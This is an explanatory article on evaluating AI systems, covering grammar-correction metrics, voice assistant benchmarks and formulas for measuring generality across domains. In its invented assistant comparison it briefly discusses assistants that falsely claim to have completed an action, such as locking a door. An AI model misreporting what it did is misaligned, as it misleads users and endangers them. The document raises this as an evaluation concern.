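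Asking a model to undo unnecessary changes doesn't necessarily work. *Leveraging What's Overfixed* (2025) reports that overall performance fell when three older GPT models were given deliberately overcorrected sentences to clean up.

Labib and colleagues examined 1,730 corrections in which their fine-tuned GPT-4o differed from the expert reference, to see how often the difference was a mistake. Two other language models judged which version was better, and two people decided the cases where those models disagreed. The judges preferred GPT-4o's version in 36% of cases and the expert's in 26%, and found them equally good in 38%. Edit matching had therefore penalised many good corrections. But language models alone decided nearly two thirds of the cases, and they may favour the way other language models write. The result also may not hold for an untuned model, which rewrites more freely.

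### Automatic scores and human rankings

Kobayashi, Mita and Komachi (2024), in *Revisiting Meta-evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction*, asked three native speakers to judge corrections of CoNLL-2014 sentences by 12 systems and by human experts. The experts had written two versions, one with minimal edits and one rewritten for fluency. The judges ranked whole sentences and, separately, marked which individual edits they would accept. Kobayashi and colleagues converted the comparisons into scores, some of which are shown below. Higher scores are better.

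| Version | Judged as whole sentences | Judged edit by edit |
|---|---|---|
| Human, rewritten for fluency | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| T5, fine-tuned | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Human, minimal edits | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| GECToR | −0.18 | −0.09 |
| No correction | −0.99 | −0.80 |

GPT-3.5, a general model that was already old in 2024, came second in both rankings, well ahead of GECToR and of the experts' minimal edits. The edit-by-edit result matters more here, because it shows that the judges would have accepted most of the changes, and didn't merely enjoy the smoother sentences.

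Without GPT-3.5 and the fluent human version, scores from the standard CoNLL-2014 program correlated fairly well with the human judgements, at 0.79. When Kobayashi and colleagues added those two, the correlation fell to −0.24, and using fourteen extra sets of reference edits raised it only to −0.15. The correlations for two metrics built on BERT stayed at about 0.93. *Rethinking Evaluation Metrics for Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) found that many metrics rank systems better when they follow the human judges' procedure more closely, and emphasised comparing systems sentence by sentence.

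Bryant and colleagues warn in their survey that human judgements are highly subjective, since people may disagree about whether one major error is worse than two minor ones. People may also value qualities other than fluency. *DSGram* (2024) cites a study in which reviewers rated ChatGPT best for grammar but worst or second-worst for preserving meaning and avoiding overcorrection.

A sentence from Wu and colleagues' test shows why both verdicts can be reasonable. A student wrote that exercising "is helpful for family potential disease". Grammarly changed this to "a family's potential disease", which is grammatical but still makes little sense. ChatGPT wrote that exercise is helpful "in preventing potential family diseases". The student probably meant this, but the correction is a guess, and a teacher might prefer to ask the student.

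### Human scores and the "Expert" rating

Bryant and Ng (2015), in *How Far are We from Fully Automatic High Quality Grammatical Error Correction?*, had ten native speakers correct all the CoNLL-2014 essays. Many had experience of language teaching, proofreading or linguistics. One made 5,560 edits and another made 2,391. Each of the ten produced a different version of a student's sentence beginning "To put it in the nutshell".

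Bryant and Ng then scored people against one another's corrections, using up to nine others as the reference, and nobody scored above 75. A score of 100 is therefore an unrealistic target. Gemini's 67.1 can't be compared directly with 75, though, because the usual test has only two sets of reference edits, and a system generally scores higher when it can match any of nine.

Machines were close to the human average by 2018 in studies that used the larger set of references. *Near Human-Level Performance in Grammatical Error Correction with Hybrid Machine Translation* (2018) describes a system that reached almost 100% of the human average, with higher precision than people but lower recall. *Efficient Grammatical Error Correction Via Multi-Task Training and Optimized Training Schedule* (2023) reports that ChatGPT scored slightly below the human average and a fine-tuned model well above it.

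The two studies aren't enough to support the "Expert" rating that Grammarly received in 2023, which requires a system to do at least as well as 90% of skilled adults. Beating the average corrector shows only that a system is roughly in the upper half. Ten people are also too few, since a system exactly at the 90th percentile would have a 35% chance of beating all ten. Neither study included Grammarly.

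As with toxicity ratings, percentiles from edit matching reward agreement with other people. An excellent editor who found errors that the other nine had missed would lose precision for each one. F0.5 also favours cautious correctors, and developers can tune a system for that metric, while the ten people were just correcting text.

In a better test, several dozen professional editors and each system would correct the same essays, and other editors would rank the results without knowing who produced them. The study by Kobayashi and colleagues comes closest to this. If anything, it supports a high rating for general models more than for checkers like GECToR, which ranked below the experts' minimal edits.

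### What "narrow" means for a modern checker

*Can Grammarly and ChatGPT accelerate language change?* (2025) reports that Grammarly began in 2009 mainly as a tool for correcting grammar and later added broader feedback on writing. Grammarly now also has a generative assistant that drafts and rewrites text on instruction. A user who asks it for a letter of complaint is using a general model inside a product that most people know as a grammar checker.

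The label "narrow" therefore fits Grammarly's correction function better than the whole product. Wu and colleagues tested only this function, since they accepted Grammarly's correctness suggestions and ignored its advice on clarity and style. An evaluator who tested Grammarly's assistant instead would compare one language model with another, and the result would depend largely on the instructions each company had added.

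A grammar corrector fine-tuned from a general model may still be able to do other tasks. The evaluator can check this by giving it some from the task set. In the test by Wu and colleagues, ChatGPT sometimes responded to sentences that looked like questions or requests instead of correcting their grammar.

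## Comparing voice assistants with general models

Voice assistants are harder to label as specialised or general than toxicity classifiers or grammar checkers. The older versions of Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant were each a collection of separate skills sharing one voice interface, though they seemed like single systems with many abilities. They covered many topics, but none in depth.

Alexa's shopping advice shows how an assistant can cover a domain shallowly. In its *Annual Digital Assistant IQ Test* of July 2018, the investment firm Loup Ventures expected Alexa to be the best assistant for commerce. When asked where to buy a new set of golf clubs, Alexa named one right-handed women's set that Amazon recommended, which didn't answer the question. A rating can reflect either an assistant's breadth or its shallowness, which is partly why the European readiness chart credited such assistants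 with many domains while the OECD gave Siri only a low level 2 for language.

### How errors multiply

To turn on the kitchen light, an assistant has to hear the command, match it to the right request and carry it out. Suppose it hears 95% of commands well enough, matches 92% of those correctly, and carries out 97% of the ones it has matched. Its success rate for the whole task is

$$0.95 \times 0.92 \times 0.97 \approx 0.85$$

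Each step succeeds more than 90% of the time, but about one command in seven fails. If failures are independent, someone who gives ten commands a day has a 19% chance of a day without a failure. Combined commands fail more often. For "Turn off the lights and set a timer", the assistant must hear correctly once but match and act correctly twice, so the success rate falls to about 76%.

Multiplying the success rates of the steps gives the whole-task rate only if the evaluator measures each step on commands that passed the previous one. If a developer tests the matching software on perfect transcripts, the result may not hold for real ones. It is safer to measure the whole task directly and use the separate rates to find where failures occur. Some general models process speech without first transcribing it, so the whole-task rate may be the only one available for them.

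Speech recognition errors also affect the comparison when the general model gets typed requests. If a voice assistant carries out 85% of spoken commands and a language model carries out 90% of typed ones, the language model seems five points better. But only the assistant's score includes errors in recognising speech. If the language model also had to rely on software that recognises 95% of commands correctly, its rate would drop to 85.5%, half a point above the assistant's.

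### Fixed lists of questions

In its 2018 test, Loup Ventures asked four assistants on phones the same 800 questions. The questions covered five categories: local ("Where is the nearest coffee shop?"), commerce, navigation, information and commands ("Remind me to call Steve at 2pm today"). The testers recorded whether the assistant understood each question and whether it responded correctly. The third column below is a calculation that assumes no misunderstood question got a correct response.

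| Assistant | Misunderstood | Understood, but wrong or no answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Assistant | 0 | about 116 | 86% |
| Siri | 11 | about 161 | 79% |
| Alexa | 13 | about 296 | 61% |
| Cortana (Microsoft) | 19 | about 365 | 52% |

Mishearing explains very few of the failures, and nearly all of the misunderstood questions contained a proper noun, such as the name of a local restaurant. Even perfect hearing would have raised Alexa's score by less than two points. Most of the trouble came later in the chain, where the assistant had no suitable skill or gave a poor answer. (A tester working through a list probably also speaks more clearly than somebody cooking dinner.)

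Scores rose in 2019, to 92.9% for Google Assistant, 83% for Siri and 79.8% for Alexa, according to MacRumors' *Siri Answers 83% of Questions Correctly in Test* (2019). Although Google Assistant won overall, ETCentric's *Google Assistant Wins Top Spot in Loup Ventures IQ Test* (2019) reports that Siri led it on commands, by 93% to 86%, but was far behind on information, by 76% to 96%. For a user who makes only these two kinds of request, Siri is the better assistant if commands, such as controlling lamps or music, make up more than about 74% of the requests.

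The device can also affect the result. Alexa scored 61% in the phone test but 73% in Loup Ventures' *Annual Smart Speaker IQ Test* that December. Alexa may have improved in the meantime, but the iPhone app also couldn't set alarms or reminders or send messages. Although 61% is a fair score for the app, it is a poor guide to how Alexa performs on an Echo speaker. Loup Ventures thought it pointless to compare an assistant on a phone with one on a speaker.

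Trends over several years are also uncertain. Loup Ventures rewrote its questions before the 2018 phone test to keep up with what assistants could do, and the navigation scores fell as a result. It still reported gains over 15 months of 13 points for Siri and 11 for Google Assistant. Some of the change must be due to the new questions, but the totals don't show how much.

A different list of questions can change the ranking. TechTarget's *Full benefits of voice assistant tech yet to be realized* describes another benchmark from 2018, in which Alexa gave adequate responses to 25% of the questions, Google to 23%, Cortana to 12% and Siri, which came second in the other test, to 11%.

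Perficient's *Rating the Smarts of the Digital Personal Assistants in 2019* (2019) put 4,999 queries to seven devices and, unlike the Loup totals, separated the questions a device answered at all from those it answered fully and correctly. This distinction is useful because an assistant that attempts few questions but is usually right needs different improvements from one that attempts them all and is often wrong.

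Testers have also used question lists to compare assistants with general models. In June 2025, Gene Munster, who had run the Loup tests, graded several systems on 50 questions. *Gene Munster's grades* (MacDailyNews, 2025) reports that Siri got an F, Siri with help from ChatGPT got a B, and ChatGPT alone got an A. Getting help from ChatGPT delayed Siri's answers by five to ten seconds. Fifty questions are enough to separate an A from an F, but too few to show which of two good systems is better.

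### Finished tasks in the home

An evaluator can mark a factual answer by reading it, but has to check a command by its effect, because an assistant can reply "OK, turning off the light" while the light stays on. Loup Ventures connected smart plugs, lamps and a dimmer switch for its tests, so some of its commands had a visible result. In a full test of this kind, the evaluator puts every device into a known state, plays a recorded command, and then checks the device. Each system should get the same recordings, with several people speaking at different distances and sometimes with a television on in the background.

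Testing single commands isn't enough, because some faults appear only in a sequence. *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats* (Keverenge, 2026) describes two that Google fixed in November 2026 in Gemini for Home, its replacement for Google Assistant. The assistant sometimes lost the context when users had just turned off the living room lights and asked for them back on. It also sometimes said nothing was playing when users asked it to stop the music. A list of 800 unconnected questions could easily miss the first fault, and a test that always began with nothing playing would miss the second.

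Home tests are also a hard place to compare assistants with humans, because almost any adult can hear "turn on the kitchen light" and press the switch. If most people get 49 or 50 out of 50 such commands right, an assistant that gets 47 right is worse than nearly all of them, even though its success rate is 94%. This is hard to reconcile with the "Competent" rating that assistants received in 2023, which requires performing at least as well as the median skilled adult. On factual questions, however, Google Assistant, which scored 93% on information in 2018, would surely have beaten most people without a search engine.

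### Speech benchmarks for general models

Researchers have built separate tests for language models that people talk to. *VoiceBench* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2024) points out that earlier work mostly tested speech recognition, or general knowledge with clean recordings. It uses real and synthetic spoken instructions and varies the speaker, the surroundings and the content. *VoiceAssistant-Eval* (2025) adds tasks that involve speaking and looking at images, and describes several of the other benchmarks discussed below.

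| Benchmark | Material | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| VoiceBench | Real and synthetic instructions, with varied accents and noise | Knowledge, following instructions, safety |
| VocalBench | About 9,400 items covering 16 skills | Content, sound of the voice, conversation, resistance to noise |
| SOVA-Bench | Spoken questions and voice recordings | Knowledge, recognising emotion, gender and age, spoken replies |
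| VoiceAssistant-Eval | Speech, music, other sounds and images | Listening, speaking and viewing |
| VoiceAgentBench | Over 6,000 synthetic spoken queries | Choosing and filling in commands to software, refusing unsafe requests |

Most of these tests mainly measure how well a model answers spoken questions, rather than how well it handles everyday smart speaker tasks. VoiceBench, for instance, scores the text of the model's response, so a model could do very well on it without being able to dim a lamp. VoiceAssistant-Eval scores speech quality separately.

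*VoiceAgentBench* (2025) comes closest to testing what a voice assistant does. Each ordinary query has an expected tool call, a structured command with the details filled in, much like the intents and slots of older assistants. The simplest items supply one tool and test whether the model fills in the details correctly. Harder items require the model to choose a tool from a list, call several independent tools, use the result of one call in the next, or collect the details over several turns of conversation. The benchmark also covers six Indian languages, including Hindi and Tamil.

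A correct tool call doesn't guarantee a completed task, because a device such as a lamp may be offline. Synthetic speech also has no mumbling or mid-sentence changes of mind unless someone adds them. Older voice assistants can't readily run the benchmark, because they are closed products with fixed skills and can't accept its list of tools. To compare a language model with one of these assistants, an evaluator has to give the model access to the same lamps, calendar and music service that the assistant controls.

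### Coverage, success and requests outside the range

As with the other tools, coverage and performance need separate figures. A fair comparison of assistants should report three results:

1. **Coverage:** the share of request types that the system can handle at all.
2. **Success:** the share of requests it completes within the types it covers.
3. **Response outside its range:** what it does with the remaining requests. It may admit that it can't help, do the wrong thing, or claim to have done something it hasn't.

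Before the main test, the evaluator should decide which types of request each system covers, for example by counting a type as covered if the system completes at least one of five trial requests. Otherwise the evaluator might be tempted to call a type "not covered" after a system fails at it, which would raise that system's success rate.

The list of request types should draw on more than records of what people asked the old assistant, because users learn what works and stop asking for the rest. Christoffel (2026), in *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*, recalls using the old Siri only for reminders, timers, music and messages, because he had learned from its shortcomings not to try other things. Records from such users would make the old Siri's coverage look nearly complete. Asking households what they would like help with gives a fairer list.

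In this invented example, an evaluator tests 40 request types with 25 recorded requests each. The language model covers 32 of the types, including all 16 that the old assistant covers.

| Result | Old assistant | Language model with device access |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 16 of 40 types (40%) | 32 of 40 types (80%) |
| Success within covered types | 376 of 400 (94%) | 688 of 800 (86%) |
| Success on the 16 shared types | 376 of 400 (94%) | 360 of 400 (90%) |
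| Success on the shared types within two seconds | 364 of 400 (91%) | 248 of 400 (62%) |
| Outside its range: admits it can't help | 540 of 600 (90%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Outside its range: wrong action or false claim | 60 of 600 (10%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |

Over all 1,000 requests, the language model succeeds 69% of the time and the old assistant 38%. Within the request types each system covers, the old assistant's success rate is eight points higher, but the language model's rate includes 16 types that the old assistant can't attempt. On the types both cover, the old assistant leads by four points, or by 29 if the user won't wait more than two seconds.

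The better choice for a household depends on what it asks for. Leaving delay aside, the language model completes 55% of requests outside the 16 shared types, and the old assistant completes none. The old assistant is therefore the better choice only if at least 93% of the household's requests are for the shared types. That share is plausible, since plenty of people use a smart speaker for lights, timers, music and little else.

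The last row deserves more attention than it usually gets, because an assistant that falsely claims to have locked the back door is dangerous, while one that admits it can't is only a nuisance. Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, such as those in *VoiceAgentBench*, don't measure these false claims, because a request to lock the door is harmless.

### The rebuilt assistants in late 2026

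Amazon, Google and Apple have all rebuilt their assistants on language models. Alexa+ and Gemini for Home are gradually replacing the older software in people's homes, and Apple released its new assistant, Siri AI, with iOS 27 in September 2026.

Voice assistants clearly cover more tasks than they used to. Alexa+ can now book a holiday (Wilmot, 2026, *Your Echo smart speaker can now book your holiday*). In *Siri Successes and Failures*, podfeet (2026) asked Siri about a half-remembered donation to the makers of an app, and within a second or two Siri found the thank-you email and a completed reminder. In *A Day in the Life of Siri AI*, Pogue (2026) photographed a restaurant bill and had Siri work out what each of his friends owed.

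David Pogue put 125 requests to the new Siri. Six Colors' *David Pogue tests Siri AI* (2026) describes some surprising successes and a few failures, and argues that Apple most needs to connect Siri to more apps, including Health. The missing connections are mainly a gap in coverage. But Pogue chose the requests himself, so even an exact success rate wouldn't show how Siri does with an ordinary user's requests. Pixel Envy's *Siri Takes on Siri, Now Old Enough to Drive* used a stricter method, repeating demonstration requests that its writer had first tried in 2018. The old Siri always had trouble with "near my office" in a request for a romantic Italian restaurant, while a preview of the new one handled it without error. But developers know their own demonstrations well, so success on those requests is weaker evidence than success on new ones.

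Reports about the old core tasks are much more mixed. Heer (2026), in *Siri A.I. Is the Real Deal*, calls the new Siri really capable but complains that it takes several seconds to pause audio, which he remembers being at least a little faster. podfeet reports that requests made on long walks have become "very hit or miss", and Persaud (2026), in *4 Of The Biggest Problems I Have With Siri AI*, mentions inconsistent bugs. mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026) describes a user who had controlled lights, timers, alarms, shopping lists and radio with Alexa for years. He switched Alexa+ off after a week because, in his view, Amazon had spoiled what used to work. In contrast, Federico Viticci, quoted in *Siri AI Beta* (2026), found the new Siri dramatically better at typical Siri tasks and able to set several timers with one command.

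Some of the losses may be temporary. *Google Home Speaker's response times have gotten so sluggish, users report* (Diaz, 2026) relayed complaints in July 2026 about Google's new speaker and other devices, and *Google Home Speaker Review* (Doud, 2026) still called the speaker "slow" in August. By late November, *Gemini for Home is winning praise from new users* (Steele, 2026) described people who were impressed by how quickly Gemini switched their lights. Keverenge also reported that Google had by then finished rolling out faster responses to common commands for its early-access users.

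These are impressions, many of them from one person, and they can't establish how large any gain or loss was. Even a small change in reliability takes a lot of testing to confirm. If failures on simple commands rose from 2% to 5%, someone who gives ten commands a day would go from one failure every five days to one every two days, and would probably be annoyed. But to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator would need about 600 commands with each version, or two months of use per version at ten commands a day.

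Where users can still switch Alexa+ off, an evaluator can test both versions of Alexa on the same speaker with the same lamps, alternating between them so that network problems don't affect only one. Using recorded commands would make the tests much quicker. Google's assistants can be compared this way only until August 2027, when Google will retire Google Assistant from smart home devices.

A rebuilt assistant can become more general while getting worse at the tasks people bought it for. Suppose the standard in the invented example is 90% success on each request type. The old assistant might meet it on 14 types, and the language model on 9 of those plus 8 new ones. The language model is then more general, by 17 types to 14, but it misses the standard on five types that the old assistant handled well. If a success must also come within two seconds, the language model averages only 62% on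 the shared types, and the old assistant could easily be the more general one.

A company could try to avoid this trade-off by keeping the old software for lamps and timers and sending everything else to the language model. But something then has to sort the requests, which adds another step. If the sorting is right 98% of the time, a success rate of 94% on the old tasks falls to about 92%.

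## Calculating generality from the results

Suppose an evaluator tests a specialist, such as a grammar checker, a small assistant, such as a language model that runs on a phone, and a large model, such as a leading chatbot. The test covers ten domains, each with 100 items spread evenly over difficulties from 0 to 5. These invented results show the share of items each system solved. The first four rows pool all ten domains.

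| Difficulty | Specialist | Small assistant | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 to 2 | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| 2 to 4 | 10% | 0% | 50% |
| 4 to 5 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| **Score by domain** | 1.0 in one, 0 in nine | 0.2 in all ten | 0.6 in all ten |

The specialist solves every item in its own domain, which supplies a tenth of the items at every difficulty. The small assistant solves only the easiest fifth of the items in each domain. Any of the three systems can rank as the most general, depending on how the evaluator calculates a score from these results.

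### Counting tasks above a threshold

The simplest method is to count the domains in which a system reaches the standard. The result can depend heavily on where the evaluator sets that standard.

| Threshold | Specialist | Small assistant | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 0.7 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

At a threshold of 0.7, the specialist is the most general of the three, because it is the only one that reaches 0.7 on any task. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo (2018, in *I.G*) points out that changing the threshold changes a task's difficulty, and so in effect creates another task. The rows of the table therefore describe performance on three different sets of tasks.

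A count is also unstable when a system's scores are close to the threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, the large model would reach the standard in each domain only slightly more than half the time, because it has an even chance of answering each item between difficulties 2 and 4 correctly. Its count would be between three and eight domains in about 95% of tests.

Counting how many standards a system meets, unlike averaging its scores, doesn't require the scores to be on a common scale. An evaluator can set the standard for grammar at the median editor's score and the standard for household commands at a 90% success rate. An average of an editing score and a command success rate is much harder to interpret.

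If the scores are on a common scale, the evaluator can avoid choosing a threshold by plotting the share of domains passed at every threshold from 0 to 1. The specialist passes 10% of the domains at every threshold. The small assistant passes all of them up to 0.2 and none above that. The area under each line is 10% for the specialist, 20% for the small assistant and 60% for the large model. These areas equal the systems' arithmetic mean scores, because the mean is the same as the share of domains passed, averaged over all thresholds.

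### Arithmetic and geometric means

An arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by their number. A geometric mean multiplies the *n* scores and takes the *n*th root:

$$A = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_n}{n} \qquad G = (s_1 \times s_2 \times \dots \times s_n)^{1/n}$$

| | Specialist | Small assistant | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 20% | 60% |

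An arithmetic mean allows success in one domain to make up for failure in another. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to this in the ten-domain framework of Hendrycks and colleagues. A system with 90% for speed and 0% for storing memories earns nine points from those two domains, and so does a system with 90% for knowledge and 0% for speed. Reynolds argues that failing to store memories is more serious, because a system that can't retain anything new between sessions lacks something essential to general intelligence.

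The geometric mean prevents this kind of compensation, because a single zero makes the whole result zero. That is reasonable if the domains depend on one another. For example, a system that reads and plans well but remembers nothing may be unable to finish any long project. However, the geometric mean doesn't fully answer Reynolds's objection, because a zero for speed is as damaging as a zero for memory. An evaluator who wanted to treat them differently would have to give the domains different weights and justify the weights.

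The geometric mean is also very sensitive to small scores. If the specialist scored 1% instead of 0% in each of its nine weak domains, its geometric mean would rise from 0% to 1.6%. At 10% in each, it would be 12.6%. Doubling one score from 1% to 2% raises the mean by the same factor as doubling another from 40% to 80%, although the first change may result from one lucky answer.

Like any average, both means also hide differences between individual items. Reynolds (2026) warns in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that a later conclusion may depend on those differences.

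### The coherence-based measure

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* avoids choosing between the two means by averaging over a whole family of them. For any number *p* other than zero, the generalised mean of the scores is

$$A_p = \left(\frac{s_1^p + s_2^p + \dots + s_n^p}{n}\right)^{1/p}$$

When *p* is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores even more. The coherence score is the average of *A*ₚ over all values of *p* from −1 to 1:

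$$C = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} A_p \, dp$$

A system with equal scores in every domain has the same mean at every *p*, so its coherence score equals its ordinary average. The more uneven a system's scores are, the further its coherence score falls below that average. The first two rows below give the paper's results for the domain scores in *A Definition of AGI*, and the other rows are calculations for comparison.

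| System | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 16% | 0% | 24% |
| Specialist | 10% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Small assistant | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Perfect in nine domains, zero in one | 90% | 25% | 0% | 38% |

(The paper's total for GPT-5 is 58 instead of 57, apparently because of one extra point for working memory.)

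GPT-5 scores zero for storing memories, so its true geometric mean is zero. The table shows 16% only because the paper replaces every zero with one millionth, so that a single zero doesn't make the whole mean zero. If the replacement were one ten-thousandth, GPT-5's geometric mean would be 25%, and if it were one trillionth, about 4%. The paper describes the replacement as a minimal detectable competence, but no test of GPT-5 measured such a value.

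One weak domain can therefore dominate the result. The paper gives the example of a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% for storing memories and matches GPT-5 in every other domain. Its arithmetic mean would be 61%, three points higher than GPT-5's, but its coherence score would rise from 24% to about 55%. The formula would produce the same jump for any domain that rose from zero to 30%, although someone who believes that memory limits nearly everything else a system can do may find the jump appropriate in this case.

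The result also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the tasks. GPT-5 scored 70% for reasoning, which combines five parts, but it scored zero on one of them, adapting to changing rules. If the evaluator uses a weighted geometric mean within each domain as well, reasoning falls from 70% to 19% and hearing from 60% to almost nothing. The paper concludes that the published domain scores are too generous. That may be true, but a long enough list of subtasks will contain something that any given system can't do, and people would score zero on some of them too.

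As further support for GPT-5's 24%, the paper cites ARC-AGI-2, a set of difficult visual puzzles on which two versions of GPT-5 scored 10% and 18%. Those scores are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because the puzzles' makers could have chosen easier ones, which would have raised the percentages without any change in the model.

The choice of mean can reverse a ranking even when no score is zero. The paper also applies its method to 17 benchmarks that Google used to compare leading models in late 2025. GPT-5.1 has a higher arithmetic mean than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58.2% to 56.5%), but Claude has the higher geometric mean (42% to 40%) and the higher harmonic mean (17% to 11%). Much of the difference comes from one test of understanding computer screens, on which GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% and Claude 36.2%. Gemini 3 Pro is ahead of both on every mean, with an arithmetic mean of 72%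 and a coherence score of 67%.

### Capability and spread

None of these methods takes account of which items a system gets wrong. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) shows why this matters with two imaginary agents that both average 0.625 over six tasks. The first has middling scores on every task. The second does very well on four tasks and fails two completely, so its scores vary much more (a variance of 0.203 against 0.016) and it looks more specialised. But the second agent fails on difficult items, while the first also fails easy ones and gets everything wrong in one subject.

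Variance is a poor measure of generality for other reasons too. *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* (Hernández-Orallo, 2019) points out that the variance of right-or-wrong answers is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of correct answers, so it adds no information beyond the average. Also, if generality meant similar success on every task, an agent that failed every task would be completely general.

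Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues instead call an agent fully general if it can do all tasks up to the same level of difficulty. They measure how close it comes to this from its agent characteristic curve. Let *ψ*(*h*) be the share of items of difficulty *h* that it solves. Its capability, Ψ, is the area under the curve:

$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh$$

Capability has the same unit as difficulty. If an agent solves everything up to difficulty 3 and nothing beyond, its capability is 3.

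The next step is to find out whether the agent's successes are on easy or difficult items. The first moment of the curve, *M*, weights each success by its difficulty:

$$M = \int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh$$

Dividing *M* by Ψ gives the average difficulty of the successes. If the curve is a perfect step, with every item solved up to Ψ and none after it, the average is Ψ/2 and *M* is Ψ²/2. Every other curve with the same area has some successes further to the right, so its *M* is larger. Doubling the excess and taking the square root gives the spread, *S*, which is again in units of difficulty. Generality is its reciprocal:

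$$S = \sqrt{2M - \Psi^2} \qquad \text{generality} = \frac{1}{S}$$

For the large model in the example, the calculation is

$$\Psi = (2 \times 1) + (2 \times 0.5) = 3$$

$$M = \int_0^2 h\,dh + \int_2^4 0.5h\,dh = 2 + 3 = 5$$

$$S = \sqrt{(2 \times 5) - 3^2} = 1$$

The specialist's curve is flat at 0.1 from difficulty 0 to 5, while the small assistant's is a perfect step at 1.

| | Specialist | Small assistant | Large model |
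|---|---|---|---|
| Capability Ψ | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| First moment *M* | 1.25 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Spread *S* | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Generality 1/*S* | 0.67 | infinite | 1 |

So the small assistant is the most general, although the large model solves everything the small assistant can and much more. Spread measures how gradually success changes to failure as difficulty rises. If a system always succeeds up to one difficulty, then succeeds half the time up to a second, its spread is half the distance between the two difficulties. If success falls off along a normal distribution, spread equals that distribution's standard deviation.

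The metric separates generality from capability, two properties that people usually combine, so the result seems odd if "general" means "able to do many things". *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018), which proposes an earlier metric of this kind, compares an agent that is perfect up to difficulty 5 with one that is perfect up to difficulty 2. Both have the same generality, but the first is more capable. Evaluators should publish the generality figure only with the capability figure, because a program that fails every item also has a spread of zero.

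High generality helps a user predict from an item's difficulty whether a system will solve it. If the small assistant fails an item, it will also fail every harder one, and if it solves an item, it will also solve every easier one. The large model is less predictable between difficulties 2 and 4, and a user can't tell from the specialist's curve which items it will solve.

### How the pool of tasks changes the result

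If the evaluator pools only the items from the specialist's own domain, the specialist's curve becomes a perfect step. The specialist then has a capability of 5 and a spread of 0, so it appears completely general. Testing a grammar checker only on grammar therefore shows how consistent it is within grammar but not how broad its abilities are.

Adding domains that the specialist can't do has a stranger effect:

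| Domains in the pool | Specialist's capability | Specialist's spread | Specialist's generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | infinite |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 2.0 |

With 100 domains, the specialist has a generality of 2, twice that of the large model, even if the large model's success rates are the same in every domain. The specialist's curve is now so close to zero everywhere that the area under it is too small to spread out much. The reciprocal of spread is therefore a poor way to compare systems with very different capabilities.

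Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues also define a normalised version, which deals with this problem. It compares a system's spread with the spreads of two other curves that have the same capability. If *q* is the highest difficulty in the test, a flat curve has a squared spread of Ψ(*q* − Ψ). The worst possible curve belongs to an agent that solves only the hardest items, and its squared spread is twice as large. The normalised spread *s* and normalised generality *γ* are

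$$s = \sqrt{\frac{S^2 - \Psi(q-\Psi)}{\Psi(q-\Psi)}} \qquad \gamma = -s$$

The intended range is from −1 for the worst curve to +1 for a perfect step, with 0 for a flat curve. But the formula as printed doesn't work for any system that is better than flat, because the number under the square root is negative. For the small assistant, *S*² is 0 and Ψ(*q* − Ψ) is 4, so the number under the root is −1.

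The remedy is a signed root, which is the square root of the number's absolute value with the original sign restored. The small assistant then has *s* = −1 and *γ* = +1. For the large model, the number under the root is (1 − 6)/6, or about −0.83, which gives *γ* = +0.91. The specialist has *γ* = 0, and this would be the same in a pool of 100 domains. An agent that solved only the items between difficulties 4 and 5 would get −1. Anyone programming the metric themselves should check these cases, or start from the R code that Hernández-Orallo has published with data from several of the experiments.

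Normalising doesn't restore information lost in pooling. A program that guesses and is right one time in ten at every difficulty has the same curve as the specialist and gets the same three figures. The large model's results are ambiguous in the same way. It could solve all of the medium items in five domains and none in the other five, instead of half of them in every domain. Its capability would still be 3 and its spread 1, but it would score 0.8 in five domains and 0.4 in the other five, so at a threshold of 0.5 it would pass five domains instead of ten. This is another reason to publish the capability profile.

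### A later version with a different formula

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that AI evaluation should aim to measure generality instead of intelligence. They give a good reason for looking at the whole curve: two systems with the same average may fail on entirely different items, one on the trivial ones and the other on the hardest. They adopt the idea that generality is the reciprocal of spread and credit it to Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues. However, they calculate spread as a kind of variance around the average difficulty of the successes, *h̄*:

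$$S^2 = \int_0^\infty (h - \bar{h})^2\,\psi(h)\,dh$$

This is a different quantity, and a perfect step no longer has a spread of zero.

| System | Original spread | Spread according to Dhar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Small assistant | 0 | 0.29 |
| Specialist | 1.5 | 1.02 |
| Large model | 1 | 1.91 |
| System that solves every item | 0 | 3.23 |

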